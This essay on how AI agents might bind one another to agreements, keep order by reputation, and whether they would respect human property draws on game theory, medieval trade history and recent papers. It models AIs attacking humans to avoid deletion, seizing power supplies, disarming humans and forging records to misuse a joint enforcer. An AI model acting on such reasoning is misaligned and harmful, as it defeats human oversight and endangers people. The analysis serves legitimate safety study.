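Game theorists have studied a simple version of mutual inspection since 2004. Each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself can cooperate safely in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. However, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that this approach is brittle, because even a harmless difference between two programs ends the cooperation. Programs that tried to analyse their opponents more flexibly did badly at first. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which the best-placed programs ignored their opponents' code.

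Language models read code much better. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and descriptive program names, and 84 per cent when they scrambled every name in the code. Models did worse on programs that acted partly at random. In a second experiment, models wrote programs to play against each other and could read the opponent's program from the previous round. Models told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents, which suggests that cheats gain less when opponents can read their code.

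Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but agents planning to hand over everything they own would want to be almost certain. The programs were also short pieces of code written for a game. An agent could send a readable program to negotiate for it, then use its weapons to overturn the result.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a way to hold an agent to a contract without looking inside the agent. The agent works inside the Airlock, a sealed software environment that holds the money, documents and access covered by the contract. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action complies with the contract, and the Airlock carries out the action only if the proof is correct. Checking a proof is easy even when finding one is hard, so a small, simple checker can control a very capable agent.

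In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent, with a budget of €2,000 and a rule that hotels must be rated at least 7 out of 10. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. It cannot prove the hotel meets the rule, so the booking does not go through. When the agent later proves it has arranged everything, the Airlock pays the agency €300, and the family cannot withhold the money.

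Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the contract holds at every moment, even if the agent is malicious, and had a computer check the proof. They assumed that the agent can affect what the contract protects only through the Airlock. This assumption is reasonable for a travel agent, but the Airlock, like a smart contract, could not stop robot A's machines from attacking B. To make a promise of peace binding, A would have to put all its machines under the Airlock's control, and B would have to be sure that A had no others.

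The method might suit a joint enforcer better than its members. The members could put all the enforcer's weapons behind an Airlock from the day they built it, so that it could use them only after proving that someone had broken the treaty. This would come close to the programmed referee that Buchanan described. The proof would still depend on records of who did what, so a member that could forge them could turn the enforcer against an innocent rival.

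Similar tools could help when an agent's strength is hidden. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends cryptographic methods that let an agent prove it has enough money for a purchase without revealing its balance. If B could prove it had enough machines to make the fight even, without revealing where they were, A would raise its offer. But this is harder to prove than an account balance, because B might have borrowed the machines just for the proof, or they might not work.

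### Objections to the joint design

Today's AI agents run on neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that even their makers cannot read like ordinary code. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how states could reassure one another about their AI systems, lists several unsolved technical problems in proving that a system has a given property. It also notes that training with human feedback sometimes fails to produce the intended behaviour.

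Dai would reply that the parties need to check only the new agent, which they can watch from the beginning. This helps less if the new agent is also a neural network, because watching its training would show A and B what went into it but not exactly what it learned. Another reply is that if some agents had goals that others could read and verify, those agents could merge and might then defeat agents that nobody could verify. This would work only if the agents with readable goals were nearly as capable as the rest.

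A second danger is that the more capable party deliberately proposes rules for the joint design that look fair but favour it in situations the other has not thought of. Ciliberto and colleagues accept that this can happen even when enforcement is perfect. A travel contract might require a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, so an agent could keep to every clause and still deliver a useless trip. They suggest using other AI agents to search a draft for such outcomes before anyone signs, but that would favour the side with the better searcher. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also recommends cancellation periods for valuable deals, but these would be no use after a merger, because the agents that might have complained would no longer exist.

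Binding commitments can also make conflict worse. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the ability to make them could enable extortion and brinkmanship. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives an example in which two AIs each build a successor that will always demand 60 per cent of a disputed resource. If each AI locks in its demand before it can see what the other has done, the demands add up to 120 per cent and neither side can back down. An AI could promise to drop its demand if it clashed with the other side's, but the other side might exploit this by asking for more.

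As a remedy, the center proposes that both sides keep their original demands but agree in advance on a less destructive way to fight if the demands clash. For example, A and B might agree not to destroy the power station. Neither side gives up any bargaining power, so they do not need to agree on what a fair split would be. But the center thinks AIs could rule this option out by mistake by making other commitments too early.

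Finally, agents may get better at coordinating only gradually. They might learn to guarantee payments long before they could guarantee disarmament, and to merge with close copies of themselves long before they could merge with strangers. Humans would then have time to notice power concentrating and respond, and agents would still need laws and contracts to deal with those they could not merge with. Gradual progress could still end in a merger or a joint enforcer, but agents that could already guarantee most of their everyday bargains one at a time would have less to gain from that last and most dangerous step.

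## The view that AI agents would keep order without a ruler

Agents that never built a joint enforcer could still refuse to deal with cheats. If agent B cheats agent A, A can warn the others, and B may never find work again. On this view, the risk of losing future business would keep agents honest, so a private order would be enough. Refusing to deal also costs less than the fines in the experiments on punishment, because an agent that turns away a known cheat may lose a sale but avoids being the next victim.

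### When honesty pays

Suppose an agent earns 3 a round by trading honestly and can earn 5 in one round by cheating. The other agents notice the cheating with probability *q*. If they do, they exclude it for good, and it then earns 1 a round working alone. The agent values income in the next round at *δ* times the same income now. The discount factor *δ* is low if the agent is impatient or expects to stop trading soon.

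Cheating brings an extra 2 at once. Exclusion costs 2 in every later round, which is worth 2*δ* + 2*δ*² + … = 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*) today. Honesty is at least as good as cheating when

*q* × 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 2, which simplifies to *δ* ≥ 1/(1 + *q*).

A discount factor of 0.5 is enough if others notice every cheat, but it has to be 0.8 if they notice only one in four.

AI agents could meet this condition easily because they can trade so often. If an agent values income a year from now at 80 per cent of income today and makes one deal a year, others must notice at least a quarter of its cheating to keep it honest. If it makes a hundred such deals a year, its discount factor from one deal to the next is about 0.998, and others need to notice only about one cheat in 450.

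The threat does not deter an agent that cares only about finishing one job, because its discount factor is zero. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises a similar doubt about legal penalties, since AI agents may have very different motives from the people and companies that law usually deals with. The condition also assumes that other agents hear about the cheating, believe the report and act on it, all of which were problems for medieval merchants.

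### The Maghribi traders

The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants from Muslim Spain, Sicily and North Africa west of Egypt, who did business across the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Fustat, now part of Cairo, could save himself a voyage by sending his pepper to an agent in Palermo. But the agent could sell it at a high price, report a low one and keep the difference.

Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, argued that courts had limited ability to enforce such agreements, and that the traders relied on a "coalition" instead. Members hired one another as agents and never hired anyone who had cheated a member. If a cheat later sent out his own goods, the agent handling them could cheat him without damaging the agent's own reputation.

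A merchant who had lost nothing still needed a reason not to hire the cheat. Greif later explained why he would refuse, using a model in which an agent with a bad reputation is more expensive to keep honest. Suppose an agent could steal 100. If he has a good name, stealing would also lose him business worth 80 with other merchants, so his employer needs to offer only 20 in future pay to keep him honest. If nobody else will hire him, he has no other business to lose, and his employer would have to offer the full 100. Each merchant who expects the others to shun the cheat therefore saves money by shunning him too.

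This solves second-order free riding, but only while the expectation lasts. If merchants believe that only the victim's friends will react, the cheat keeps his other customers and nobody else gains by refusing him. Greif thought the merchants of Genoa were closer to this pattern and depended more on courts.

His evidence comes from letters that survived in a synagogue storeroom in Fustat. When people accused Abūn ben Sadaqa of Jerusalem of embezzling a Maghribi's money, he complained that "no one has been repudiated as much as I have been". He cleared his name but still struggled to find partners. Another trader, Khallūf ben Mūsā, sold an associate's pepper cheaply and later got a better price for his own. He shared the gain, although the law didn't require it and he planned to do less business with the man.

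Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, rejected this account. They pointed out that the traders used both Jewish and Muslim courts, often drew up formal partnerships, and worked with outsiders, and that the authorities sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. They found no example that proved a coalition had existed. In the 2012 version of the paper, they accepted that some traders belonged to a network of trusted associates, but said it had no clear membership. They thought the Maghribis combined reputation with law much as European merchants did.

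Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, answered that he had never denied the use of courts, and that the question was whether a court could keep an agent abroad honest. In the works his critics cited as evidence that it could, he counted four disputes between merchants and agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim ones. Edwards and Ogilvie had written that Abūn's accusers spoke in a court, but Greif pointed out that the word in the original letter, *majlis*, could mean any gathering place. In another case, a merchant in Fustat appealed to a court several times without making his Tunisian agent pay, while people who owed the agent money withheld it once they heard the accusation.

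Greif is less convincing about membership. He denied having described an exclusive group, but Edwards and Ogilvie quote his 1989 definition, in which members employ only other members. He agreed that courts publicized cheating, helped define it and settled some debts. The letters do show merchants punishing people who had not harmed them personally. But these merchants lived under rulers with soldiers, so we can learn little from their success about whether reputation could prevent robbery without a state.

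### A judge who could not make anyone pay

In a larger market, most traders are strangers. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) asked how strangers could trust one another at the Champagne fairs, the centre of European trade in the late twelfth and early thirteenth centuries. A merchant might deliver poor cloth and go home before the buyer noticed, and a judge at the fair had little power over someone from a distant town.

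Milgrom and colleagues first proved that honesty can last even if no two traders ever meet twice, provided that everyone knows how their current partner has behaved. The next partner can then punish the cheat. They also proved that if traders know nothing about their partners' pasts and never meet them or their later partners again, everyone cheats every time. A judge, or "law merchant", can supply the missing information. Each deal in their model has six steps:

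1. Each trader may pay the judge to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
2. They trade, and each either deals honestly or cheats.
3. A victim may pay to make a complaint, but only if he consulted the judge in step 1.
4. The judge finds out what happened and awards damages to an honest victim.
5. The cheat pays or refuses, and nobody can force him to pay.
6. The judge records any unpaid judgment, and traders who ask about the cheat in future refuse to deal with him.

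In one of their numerical examples, nobody gains by breaking the rules, even though cheating is tempting and complaints are expensive. An honest deal earns 1 and cheating earns 7. Consulting the judge costs one third, making a complaint costs 3 and the discount factor is 0.9. Half of any payment is lost on the way, so damages of 3 cost the cheat 6. This cancels his gain from cheating, and the victim recovers exactly what the complaint cost. If the cheat refuses to pay, he saves 6 but loses two thirds in every later round, which is worth 2/3 × 0.9/0.1 = 6 today. Cheaper enquiries or more frequent trade would give him a stronger reason to pay.

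The rule in step 3 is especially useful because traders who check their partners to protect their own right to complain also help to punish cheats for everyone else.

The judge might also be dishonest. He could threaten to report an honest trader as a debtor unless the trader paid him. The threat fails if traders expect that anyone who pays once will face the same demand again, because they then refuse to pay and stay away, which loses the judge his fee. Milgrom and colleagues thought it would be harder to stop a judge from taking bribes to hide a real debt. AI agents would face the same problems with whoever kept their records, though each agent could keep a copy and compare it with the others.

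States eventually took over from these judges. Milgrom and colleagues suggest that a state's main advantage was its lower cost. Because it could seize a cheat's property, traders no longer had to pay for a check before every deal. For AI agents, such a check might cost almost nothing, which would largely remove this reason for having a state. But the real fairs used more coercion than the model includes. Their organisers decided who could enter and imprisoned merchants they caught cheating.

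### Agreeing on what counts as cheating

A shared record is of little use if agents disagree about what belongs in it. Suppose B delivers a day late. A thinks B has broken the contract, but C thinks a day doesn't matter. If each agent boycotts B only over its own complaints, B may never face enough boycotts at once to make it change its behaviour. In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2011) proposed that one body could decide which acts are wrongful while ordinary members did all the punishing. They cite medieval Iceland and Gold Rush California as places that apparently had legal order without a central force.

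Their model has one seller and two buyers who pay in advance. Suppose the price is 10, delivery costs the seller 5.5 and the discount factor is 0.9. The seller saves 5.5 by failing to deliver to one buyer. If only that buyer boycotts the seller for the next round, the seller loses a profit of 4.5, worth 4.05 today, so cheating is profitable. If both buyers boycott, the loss is worth 8.1 today, which is more than the seller saved. The second buyer has to give up a profitable purchase to join the boycott. It does so because refusing would show that the system had stopped working, and it would then lose its own protection.

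Each buyer must therefore expect the system to be useful to it in future. Hadfield and Weingast conclude that the rules have to be general, stable, public and open to new kinds of complaint. If the common body always sided with C, A would have no reason to join its boycotts, and they would fail. This requirement protects weaker members only when the others need their help. In the model, if A and C could deter B by themselves, they would have no reason to boycott B for cheating the workshop owner.

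Hadfield has since applied these ideas to AI agents, which she thinks need "normative competence", the ability to work out what a group punishes and adjust to it. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), which she co-wrote, tested this by having a small language model join two others discussing difficult exam questions. The pair followed an arbitrary rule, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". If the newcomer broke the rule, the pair replied only "No response", so the newcomer couldn't draw on their reasoning.

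Newcomers who had only a record of the last ten debates to learn from mostly failed to follow the rules, even when the researchers used Anthropic's larger Claude Sonnet. Extra software for inferring rules helped, but the agents then copied habits that nobody was enforcing, and kept doing so even when the researchers penalised it. The researchers deliberately made the test hard by leaving the agents to guess why the others were ignoring them. A common body of the kind Hadfield and Weingast describe could tell them which rule they had broken.

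### Copies and false names

Merchants are easier to identify than AI agents because each has one body and usually one name. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a family that asks an AI agent to speed up its internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in systems from other companies. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because at least one of these AIs has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the systems no longer exist, and none of the rest accepts responsibility. Punishing the wrong AI would not deter the one responsible.

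*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) finds that no existing technical system can reliably attribute agents' actions across organisations as they happen. So even agents that keep detailed records of every deal may have a low chance of identifying a cheat.

A cheat can escape even more simply by changing its name. If it can return at once under a new one, it loses nothing by being excluded and always gains by cheating. Other agents could respond by making newcomers wait. Suppose newcomers have to wait two rounds, earning 1 instead of 3 in each. At a discount factor of 0.9, a cheat that starts again loses 2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.81 = 3.42, which is more than the 2 it gained by cheating. But if others notice only one cheat in four, the wait has to last six rounds, and honest newcomers have to wait too.

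Copies might be easier to control as a group. Greif's *Institutions and Impersonal Exchange* describes a "community responsibility system" in medieval Europe, under which a whole community answered for its members' dealings with outsiders. Agents could likewise hold all copies of one system responsible for what any copy does. If one of a hundred copies cheated, it would gain 2, but the hundred together would lose 200 in every later round. If all hundred cheated at once, they would gain 200, but other agents would almost certainly catch at least one, even if each cheater had only a one-in-four chance of being noticed. Group punishment works only if agents can tell which others are copies of the same system, and one false accusation could exclude a hundred honest agents.

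Arbel and colleagues would tie identity to property instead. They propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It would need a unique digital certificate to make a contract or spend money. The AIs running it would have a reason to keep out AIs with other goals, which might misuse its property, so the company should come to behave like one agent with something to lose. An A-corp depends on courts, but agents without courts could still refuse to trade with anyone who lacked a certificate. Whoever issued the certificates could then exclude an agent from the whole market, and so would have far more power than a judge at a fair.

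### When one theft is worth more than all future trade

A thief shut out of trade loses at most the value of its future trade. In the first example, with a discount factor of 0.9 and every cheat noticed, that loss is 18. The thief also gives up the 3 it would have earned from an honest deal, so it gains from any theft worth more than 21. For the agent that makes a hundred deals a year, the threshold is about 900. Frequent trade makes larger thefts unattractive, but seizing a neighbour's power station might be worth far more than 900. A thief that took enough machines might also stop needing its old trading partners, or leave them unable to respond.

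The others would then have to use force themselves, and the problem of second-order free riding would return, unless all the agents were so evenly armed that none dared to attack.

*Organizing Violence* (Bates, Greif and Singh, 2002) models two groups with no state above them. Each divides its time between work, military skills and leisure, then decides whether to raid the other. The paper concludes that in such societies "poverty can be the price of peace", because when one group produces more, the other has more to gain from raiding it, and both have to arm more heavily.

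They give two historical examples. In thirteenth-century England, demand for wool made land more valuable, and rural lords hired armed followers to defend their estates and seize more. In twentieth-century Kenya, the Kikuyu, who had no kings or chiefs, sued one another over land as coffee and the growth of Nairobi raised its price, and some later killed for it. Both places had some form of government, so neither example shows what would happen without one. But in both, people turned to violence as land became more valuable.

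The same could happen in a fast-growing economy of AI agents, since every new factory would be something else to steal. Growth would also make future trade more valuable, so an agent excluded from it would lose more. Whether reputation could keep the peace would then depend on whether an agent could gain more by seizing its neighbours' machines than by continuing to trade with them.

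## The view that humans would be protected by the same law

A human who owned a workshop or a power station could do little to an AI agent that seized it, either by fighting or by refusing to trade. Some writers think the agents would leave such property alone anyway, because the same law would protect both human property and the agents from one another. These writers disagree about why the agents would obey that law once they were much stronger than humans.

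### Retiring among robots

The economist Robin Hanson made an early case for this view in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Most of his students wanted future robots to be weak, short-lived and easy to kill. Experts he met at a workshop would accept powerful robots, but thought it very important that they have the right values. Hanson thought law mattered more than the robots' weakness or their values.

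He asked readers to imagine that they had to leave their country and choose another. They would want a place where others paid for their skills, where goods were cheap and where they didn't have to fear robbery or murder. Someone choosing a country to retire in would care less about selling skills, but just as much about safety. Few would look for a country whose people were short, sickly and stupid, or compare how people in different countries answer surveys about values.

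Hanson used the two choices to describe two periods. While robots are not vastly more capable than humans, humans should want them to be as capable as possible, because capable robots that obey the law make better trading partners. Later, humans will be like retirees, with little to sell but savings to live on. Hanson thought these savings would buy a comfortable place in a very rich economy, provided that the robots "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with humans. Another of his posts, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, says that strangers need only be similar enough to us to use trade, contracts, law and treaties.

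A reply on the forum LessWrong, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, objects that humans would do far better if AIs wanted them to flourish than if AIs with other goals traded with them. This is a good reason to try to give AIs such values, but humans would still need the law if the attempt failed.

A bigger difficulty is that humans would have nowhere else to go, whereas retirees can compare countries and leave one that starts robbing foreigners. Hanson also treats the shared law as a condition of safety without explaining why robots would keep applying it to people who had nothing to offer them. Two later arguments are attempts to explain why AIs would respect humans' rights, one while humans still have work to sell and the other after they no longer do.

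### Trade worth more than victory

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who proposed the A-corp with Arbel, argue that current law gives a capable AI reason to disable humans before they disable it. An AI owns nothing, and the company that owns it may delete or retrain it if its goals differ from the company's. Courts and police would take the company's side, and a capable AI would expect this.

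Salib and Goldstein treat humans as one player and AIs as another. To "attack" is to try to stop the other side from ever pursuing its goals, so it includes deletion as well as war. The payoffs are schematic:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | AIs: 1,000, humans: 1,000 | AIs: 5,000, humans: 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs: 0, humans: 5,000 | AIs: 3,000, humans: 3,000 |

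In this model, humans and AIs face a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack and each gets a payoff of 1,000 instead of the 3,000 each would get if neither attacked. Threatening to punish the AIs doesn't deter them, because they already expect humans to delete them.

Humans could instead give AIs limited protection, such as a law against deleting them. In Salib and Goldstein's example, when humans exploit an AI that obeys, this protection raises the AI's payoff from 0 to 1,500 and lowers the humans' payoff from 5,000 to 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to fighting, which would give it 1,000, and humans prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone, which would give them 3,000. But no such bargain would be possible if exploiting an unprotected AI that obeys were worth 3,999 to humans instead of 5,000. Humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to stop the AI from fighting, and would end up with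 less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. AIs would also have reason to doubt the promise of protection, since humans would gain by breaking it.

A contract in which both sides promised not to attack would be no better, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein therefore rely on small, ordinary contracts. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could make either side pay if it broke the deal. In their example, each completed trade gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could get from a successful surprise attack.

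To make such trade possible, they would give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. An AI without property rights could lose whatever it earned to its owner. If it couldn't sue, a trading partner could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted worse terms.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. That is true only of very patient agents. With a discount factor of *δ* from one trade to the next, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994. The agent described earlier, which makes a hundred deals a year and values next year's income at 80 per cent of today's, would get only about 1,350 from trading, so it would do better to attack. It would need at least 372 trades a year, or larger gains from each one, to prefer peace.

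Even if trade is worth more than victory, fear could still lead to war, because the solved game is what Salib and Goldstein call a "stag hunt", or assurance game. Their payoffs can be used to work out how much suspicion the peace could survive. If an AI expects to earn *V* from trade and thinks humans will attack first with probability *p*, peace gives it (1 − *p*)*V* and attacking gives it (1 − *p*) × 5,000 + *p* × 1,000. Ignoring discounting, the results are:

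| Trades expected | Value of trade | AI keeps the peace if the chance of a human attack is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 80% |

Trade worth barely more than victory would therefore offer almost no safety. Salib and Goldstein expect trade to be worth far more, but they also want humans to grant the rights early, before any AI could threaten humans. At that point humans could still take everything an AI produced. Paying the AI instead would cost them something, which would make it better evidence of their intentions than a promise.

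Supporters of this view cite evidence that trade reduces violence among humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these cases had similar abilities, and each group could keep offering the other something useful. Humans might not be able to offer AIs anything useful for long.

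Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails once human work is no longer worth buying, but they think this could take longer than most people expect. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in earnings. She does better to pay an accountant $300, even if the accountant takes an hour. Similarly, an AI with too few computer chips might pay humans to maintain its machines so that it could use all its chips for more valuable work.

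Whether trade protects humans depends on which resource the AI is short of. Humans can live without advanced chips but not without energy. If energy were scarce, the AI would use less of it by doing the maintenance itself than by leaving it to humans, and could gain by taking the world's power supply and letting humans starve. Trade would also give no protection against an AI strong enough to win a war while losing almost nothing.

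To prevent AIs from becoming that strong, Salib and Goldstein would forbid them to buy weapons or to improve themselves without human oversight. If AIs owned property, courts could fine them for breaking these rules. But this assumes that humans still control the courts. If a shared enforcer run by AIs replaced those courts, humans could no longer rely on the rules to keep AIs weak enough to need humans.

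### Why AIs might respect owners who do no work

In *The case for AI property rights* (January 2026), Guive Assadi tries to defend this view without assuming that human work stays valuable. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs. He argues that secure property is a focal point, an arrangement that each party keeps to because it expects the others to. If AIs robbed humans, every AI would have reason to fear that it might be next.

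Assadi illustrates this with Alaska, where private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, and would easily win a war if Alaskans resisted. He thinks they don't partly out of affection for Alaskans, but mainly because nobody elsewhere would feel safe afterwards, so people would work and invest less.

His main evidence that this would be expensive is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of seizing Russian industry and taking food from peasants between 1918 and 1921. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview from February 2026, he says that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation was not the only cause. The people the Bolsheviks robbed produced the country's food and goods, and the interviewer, Daniel Filan,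 objected that this reason for protecting property doesn't seem to apply to humans who produce nothing.

Assadi replied that AIs would become obsolete too. Suppose there are three kinds of AI, A, B and C, with A the least capable. If B and C robbed humans for being useless, A would see that it might be robbed too once newer systems took over its work. Like the humans, it would still own its savings but no longer be useful. B might later worry about the same thing.

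Filan asked what would happen if the best AIs never became obsolete and did 60 per cent of the work, while weaker AIs did the rest. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might refuse to work for the same wages if humans were robbed. Filan pointed out that the best AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs could destroy the computers first. Assadi added that small, cheap AIs might always be better suited to repetitive work, so the best AIs would have to build more of them. They agreed that it was unclear how easily AIs could protect computers from sabotage.

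Filan also pointed out that humans kill pigs without worrying that AIs will one day follow their example. Assadi said most people had never thought of this, whereas AIs would know that more capable AIs were coming. He also thought pigs were a poor comparison because animals do not themselves follow a rule against killing.

### How much fear would be enough

Assadi gives no formula, but an example can make his argument exact. Suppose total wealth is 1,000, of which humans own a share *h* and ten equally rich AIs own the rest. The AIs seize everything humans own and divide it equally. The seizure makes each AI less confident that it will keep its own property, which costs it a share *c* of its new wealth, perhaps through extra guards, cancelled investments or higher wages for frightened workers.

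An AI that started with wealth *w* ends with *w*(1 − *c*)/(1 − *h*), where *c* is the share of its wealth that each AI loses to the loss of confidence and *h* is the share of total wealth that humans owned. The seizure therefore leaves each AI poorer if *c* is greater than *h*.

| Humans' share | Each AI before | Each AI after, with no loss of confidence | Loss that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
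| 50% | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| 10% | 90 | 100 | 10% |
| 1% | 99 | 100 | 1% |

The loss can also be understood as the risk that an AI's own wealth will be seized next. If humans own 10 per cent of all wealth, and seizing it creates a one-in-ten chance that an AI will later lose everything, the AI gains nothing on average.

If the AIs' fear stayed the same, humans would therefore become safer as their share of wealth shrank. Assadi expects AIs to own most property eventually, because they will earn more and invest their earnings. But the fear might shrink too, since taking 1 per cent of the world's wealth from a group that does no work might worry AIs much less than taking half of it. Nobody has measured how strongly they would react, and a small change in the estimate could reverse the conclusion that humans would become safer.

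The assumption that the AIs divide the loot evenly also matters. Suppose humans own 100 and one AI takes all of it. Its wealth rises from 90 to 190, so it still gains unless the loss of confidence wipes out more than 53 per cent of its new wealth. The other nine AIs get nothing and are also harmed by the loss of confidence, so they have a reason to stop the thief. Assadi suggested in the interview that AIs might police one another in this way. A shared enforcer could then protect humans for the AIs' own benefit, although each AI would still prefer to let the others pay for it.

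Without such policing, a large number of AIs could itself be dangerous. Filan suggested that each AI might have a 0.5 per cent chance of trying to seize some human property, and that once one had done so, the others would have less reason to hold back. If a hundred AIs decided independently, the chance that at least one would try would be 39 per cent. Assadi called this "somewhat concerning".

### Assadi's conditions

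The argument works only if AIs would lose more by switching to a different focal point than they would gain. Assadi considers three alternatives: property for one supreme AI, property for AIs that are exceptionally good at coordinating, and property for AIs alone.

The first alternative would appeal to an AI that had become stronger than everyone else combined, because it would have no equals to frighten and would not need an economy run by others. Assadi's argument therefore requires many agents. He puts the chance that AIs suddenly become much more capable by improving their own software at 5 to 10 per cent.

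Assadi's argument also depends on change being gradual. AIs are already far better than humans at some tasks and worse at others, so he expects a long period in which humans and AIs work together. During this time, AIs would save, invest and sign contracts under human law. By the time human work was obsolete, the AIs' wealth would depend on the same legal system. This would require humans to let AIs own property and earn wages. Assadi thinks the danger is greater when a powerful society of AIs meets humans suddenly from outside their legal system, and he cites the history of conquest to support this.

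The second alternative becomes attractive if AIs coordinate so well that they can rob humans without fearing one another. Assadi expects them to coordinate better than humans do, but not perfectly, because they could still hide their strength, break promises or conceal flaws in a joint enforcer. He also thinks a much more skilled party need not rob a less skilled one when both live under the same law. For example, Amazon uses software and legal arrangements that a man selling ice cream on a beach may never understand, but it does not take his property. Assadi thinks humans don't trade with ants mainly because ants cannot understand an offer, but humans could still understand a simple offer from an AI.

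This condition conflicts with the hope that AIs would build a reliable joint enforcer by agreement. If the enforcer guaranteed every AI's property but not human property, AIs could rob humans without worrying about being robbed next. Humans would be safer if AIs either could not build the enforcer or gave it rules that covered humans too.

Assadi thinks the third alternative, property for AIs alone, would appeal more to AIs if humans denied them rights. AIs that owned nothing would have an obvious common interest against humans, as slaves have had against their masters. If AIs owned property and worked in companies alongside humans, disputes would more often be between mixed groups of humans and AIs. He accepts that property rights would not restrain an AI that simply wanted to hurt people. But an AI that only wanted paperclips could work and invest to buy them, and might prefer this to a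 war it could lose.

### Which humans the law would protect

Assadi proposes rights similar to those Salib and Goldstein propose, but the two arguments fail in different circumstances. Salib and Goldstein treat AIs as a single player, so their reasons for peace could still apply if all AIs merged into one, as long as it needed human workers. Assadi's reasons would no longer apply after such a merger, but they could still apply once there were no human jobs left. Under either argument, a single AI that needed nothing from humans would have no reason to leave them alone.

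Assadi also thinks that paying AIs would make them safer in another way. If an AI could keep its wages, a company would recover the cost of training it only if the AI chose to share them, so companies would have to learn to build AIs that wanted to share. Filan objected that a company able to do this could presumably make its AIs behave well without giving them property rights. Assadi replied that later AIs' values might drift from those of the first AIs, and that humans would need secure property by then.

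Assadi puts the risk of human extinction, enslavement or something similar at roughly 5 to 10 per cent even with these rights in place, and thinks it might be twice as high without them. He also expects wars and revolutions to continue, with some people losing their property.

People who own nothing would get much less from this kind of law than Hanson's retirees, who are comfortable because they already have savings. Under Salib and Goldstein's argument, people without property could live on wages while AIs still wanted their work. Once AIs no longer wanted it, the law could stop others from stealing from them, but it would not give them an income.

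## The view that humans would be left outside the law

Hanson's retirees are safe only if the law protects human owners too. According to a much older argument, strong parties make law for one another and have no reason to extend it to anyone who can neither help nor hurt them.

### Justice among near equals

In *Of Justice*, part of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume held that people keep rules of property only because the rules are useful. If nature supplied plenty of everything, nobody would bother to divide it. After a shipwreck, survivors may grab whatever will save them, no matter who owned it. Hume imagined creatures who lived among humans and could reason, but were so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought we would owe them "gentle usage" out of humanity, but not justice. They would have to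 hand over whatever we wanted, and "our permission is the only tenure" by which they would hold anything.

If AIs were in the position of Hume's humans and humans were in the position of his creatures, the person who owns the workshop next to the three robots could keep it only until one of the robots wanted it.

Gentle usage depends on the strong being humane, but Hume wrote that Europeans imagined themselves so far above the Indians that they threw off humanity as well as justice. In his AXRP interview, Assadi said AIs would probably love humans much as people love dogs, at least at first, because Anthropic's Claude already does. Filan answered that Claude is little evidence about models from other companies. Assadi agreed, but he took Claude as evidence that developers can build such an AI. He also didn't want his argument to depend on AIs' affection for humans.

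Humans may also be stronger than Hume's creatures. Assadi pointed out that weak groups have often used insurgency and terrorism to inflict heavy losses on stronger opponents. Filan added that the more valuable the AIs' property became, the more damage humans could do to it, unless the AIs were also much better at guarding it. If the AIs would gain 10 units of value by seizing everything humans owned, but humans could destroy 12 units of the AIs' property while losing, the AIs would do better to leave them alone. But humans' ability to do that much damage would also give the AIs a reason to disarm them first.

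Hume also wrote that in many countries men denied women all property and had enough combined strength to keep doing so. Yet women could commonly "break the confederacy" through their influence over individual men. A weak group might therefore win rights without becoming strong, if its members had enough influence over individual members of the strong group.

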